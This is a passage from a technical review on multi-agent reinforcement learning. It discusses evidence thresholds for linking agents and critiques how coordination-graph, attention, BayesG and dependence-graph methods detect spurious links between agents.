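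In the earlier example, a two-valued component had to beat a notional agent by a factor of 10. If useful components have a true mutual information of about 0.05 bits, the pass rates given there imply that a useful component is about 2.9 times as likely to pass as a useless one after 100 steps (57% against 20%), and about 5 times as likely after 1,000 (99% against 20%). A should therefore ignore a pass after 100 steps and act on one after 1,000. A test that detected 80% of useful components and had a 5% false detection rate would give a likelihood ratio of 16, well above the threshold.

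A would have to estimate G and L, which is difficult before it has tried the integration, but the rule still shows which way to adjust the threshold. A pan should need stronger evidence than a zoom that would bring the same gain, because a false pan divides A's experience among 12 copies instead of two. If A can reliably detect and undo mistakes, L is smaller and weaker evidence is enough. In the box task, where pushing is always best, G is zero, so no evidence of B's influence would justify adding B.

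### Learned links in deep reinforcement learning

Deep-learning methods usually don't decide separately whether to add each agent. Many use a coordination graph, which splits the team's Q-value into terms for single agents and linked pairs. According to *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026), in nearly all such methods the links are either chosen by a designer or a simple rule such as distance, or learned entirely from interaction. For example, in *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2025) train the graph and the value functions together, so the links change to improve the training objective.

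Other methods use attention, in which a neural network learns how much weight to give each neighbour's information. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) explains that this lets an agent play down less relevant neighbours. But the usual formula, a softmax, gives every neighbour a positive weight and makes the weights add up to 1, even if none of A's neighbours matter. Like a ranking, attention can show which neighbour the network uses most, but not whether any of them has influence.

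*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) applies attention to pairs of agents and actions. In one task, whether an agent should act depends on how many others are likely to act, and the trained network linked the agents' "act" options to each other. These links fit the task, but checking that the weights look plausible doesn't test for false links. In Seitzer and colleagues' simulations, where the true influences were known, attention weights identified them no better than chance.

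BayesG, the method in *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2025), comes closer to a decision about each neighbour. It controls traffic lights at up to 167 intersections without a central controller. Each intersection learns a probability of using information from each of its physical neighbours, then draws a random set of links from those probabilities. The training objective rewards good traffic flow and penalizes link probabilities that differ from a prior set by the designer. If the prior is 0.1, a link probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 1.8 nats, so the link has to improve performance enough to outweigh it.

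The prior plays a similar role to p in the threshold rule. But the method uses the training loss where Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data, so a link probability of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the neighbour has influence.

On two of the road networks, Duan and colleagues compared learned links with random ones and with using every neighbour. The learned links gave the best rewards and the random ones the worst. This is good evidence that selecting neighbours helped, but the comparison didn't check the links against known influences, so it doesn't show that the dropped links were irrelevant or that the kept ones were real.

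Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, discuss false links between agents. They use the links to decide which other agents' rewards an agent should learn from, rather than what to add to its state. To check whether agent B affects agent A, they train one network to predict B's action from B's state alone, and another to predict it from both agents' states and A's next state. If B's action affects what happens to A, the second network should predict better. They add a link if the second network's uncertainty is less than 0.9 times the first's. They chose this threshold by hand and used it in every experiment.

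Le and Ta warn that this can produce "many spurious edges". If A can see B, A's observations may help to predict B's action even when that action has no effect on A. To reduce this problem, they first train a network to filter out information about other agents. They also give rewards from unlinked agents less weight instead of ignoring them, which limits the damage from missing links.

In a foraging game, one standard algorithm scored 0.89 with the learned links, compared with 0.66 when each agent learned only from its own reward and 0.68 when all agents shared one reward. The learned links did almost as well as links based on knowledge of the game, which connected each agent to at most two others within two grid steps. In a simplified version of StarCraft, the learned links did not improve performance.

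Le and Ta compare the graphs by the rewards they lead to and don't count false links. A graph with several harmless false links could earn as much as a correct one. Researchers could measure false links directly by giving each agent a few made-up neighbours and recording how often the network links to them.
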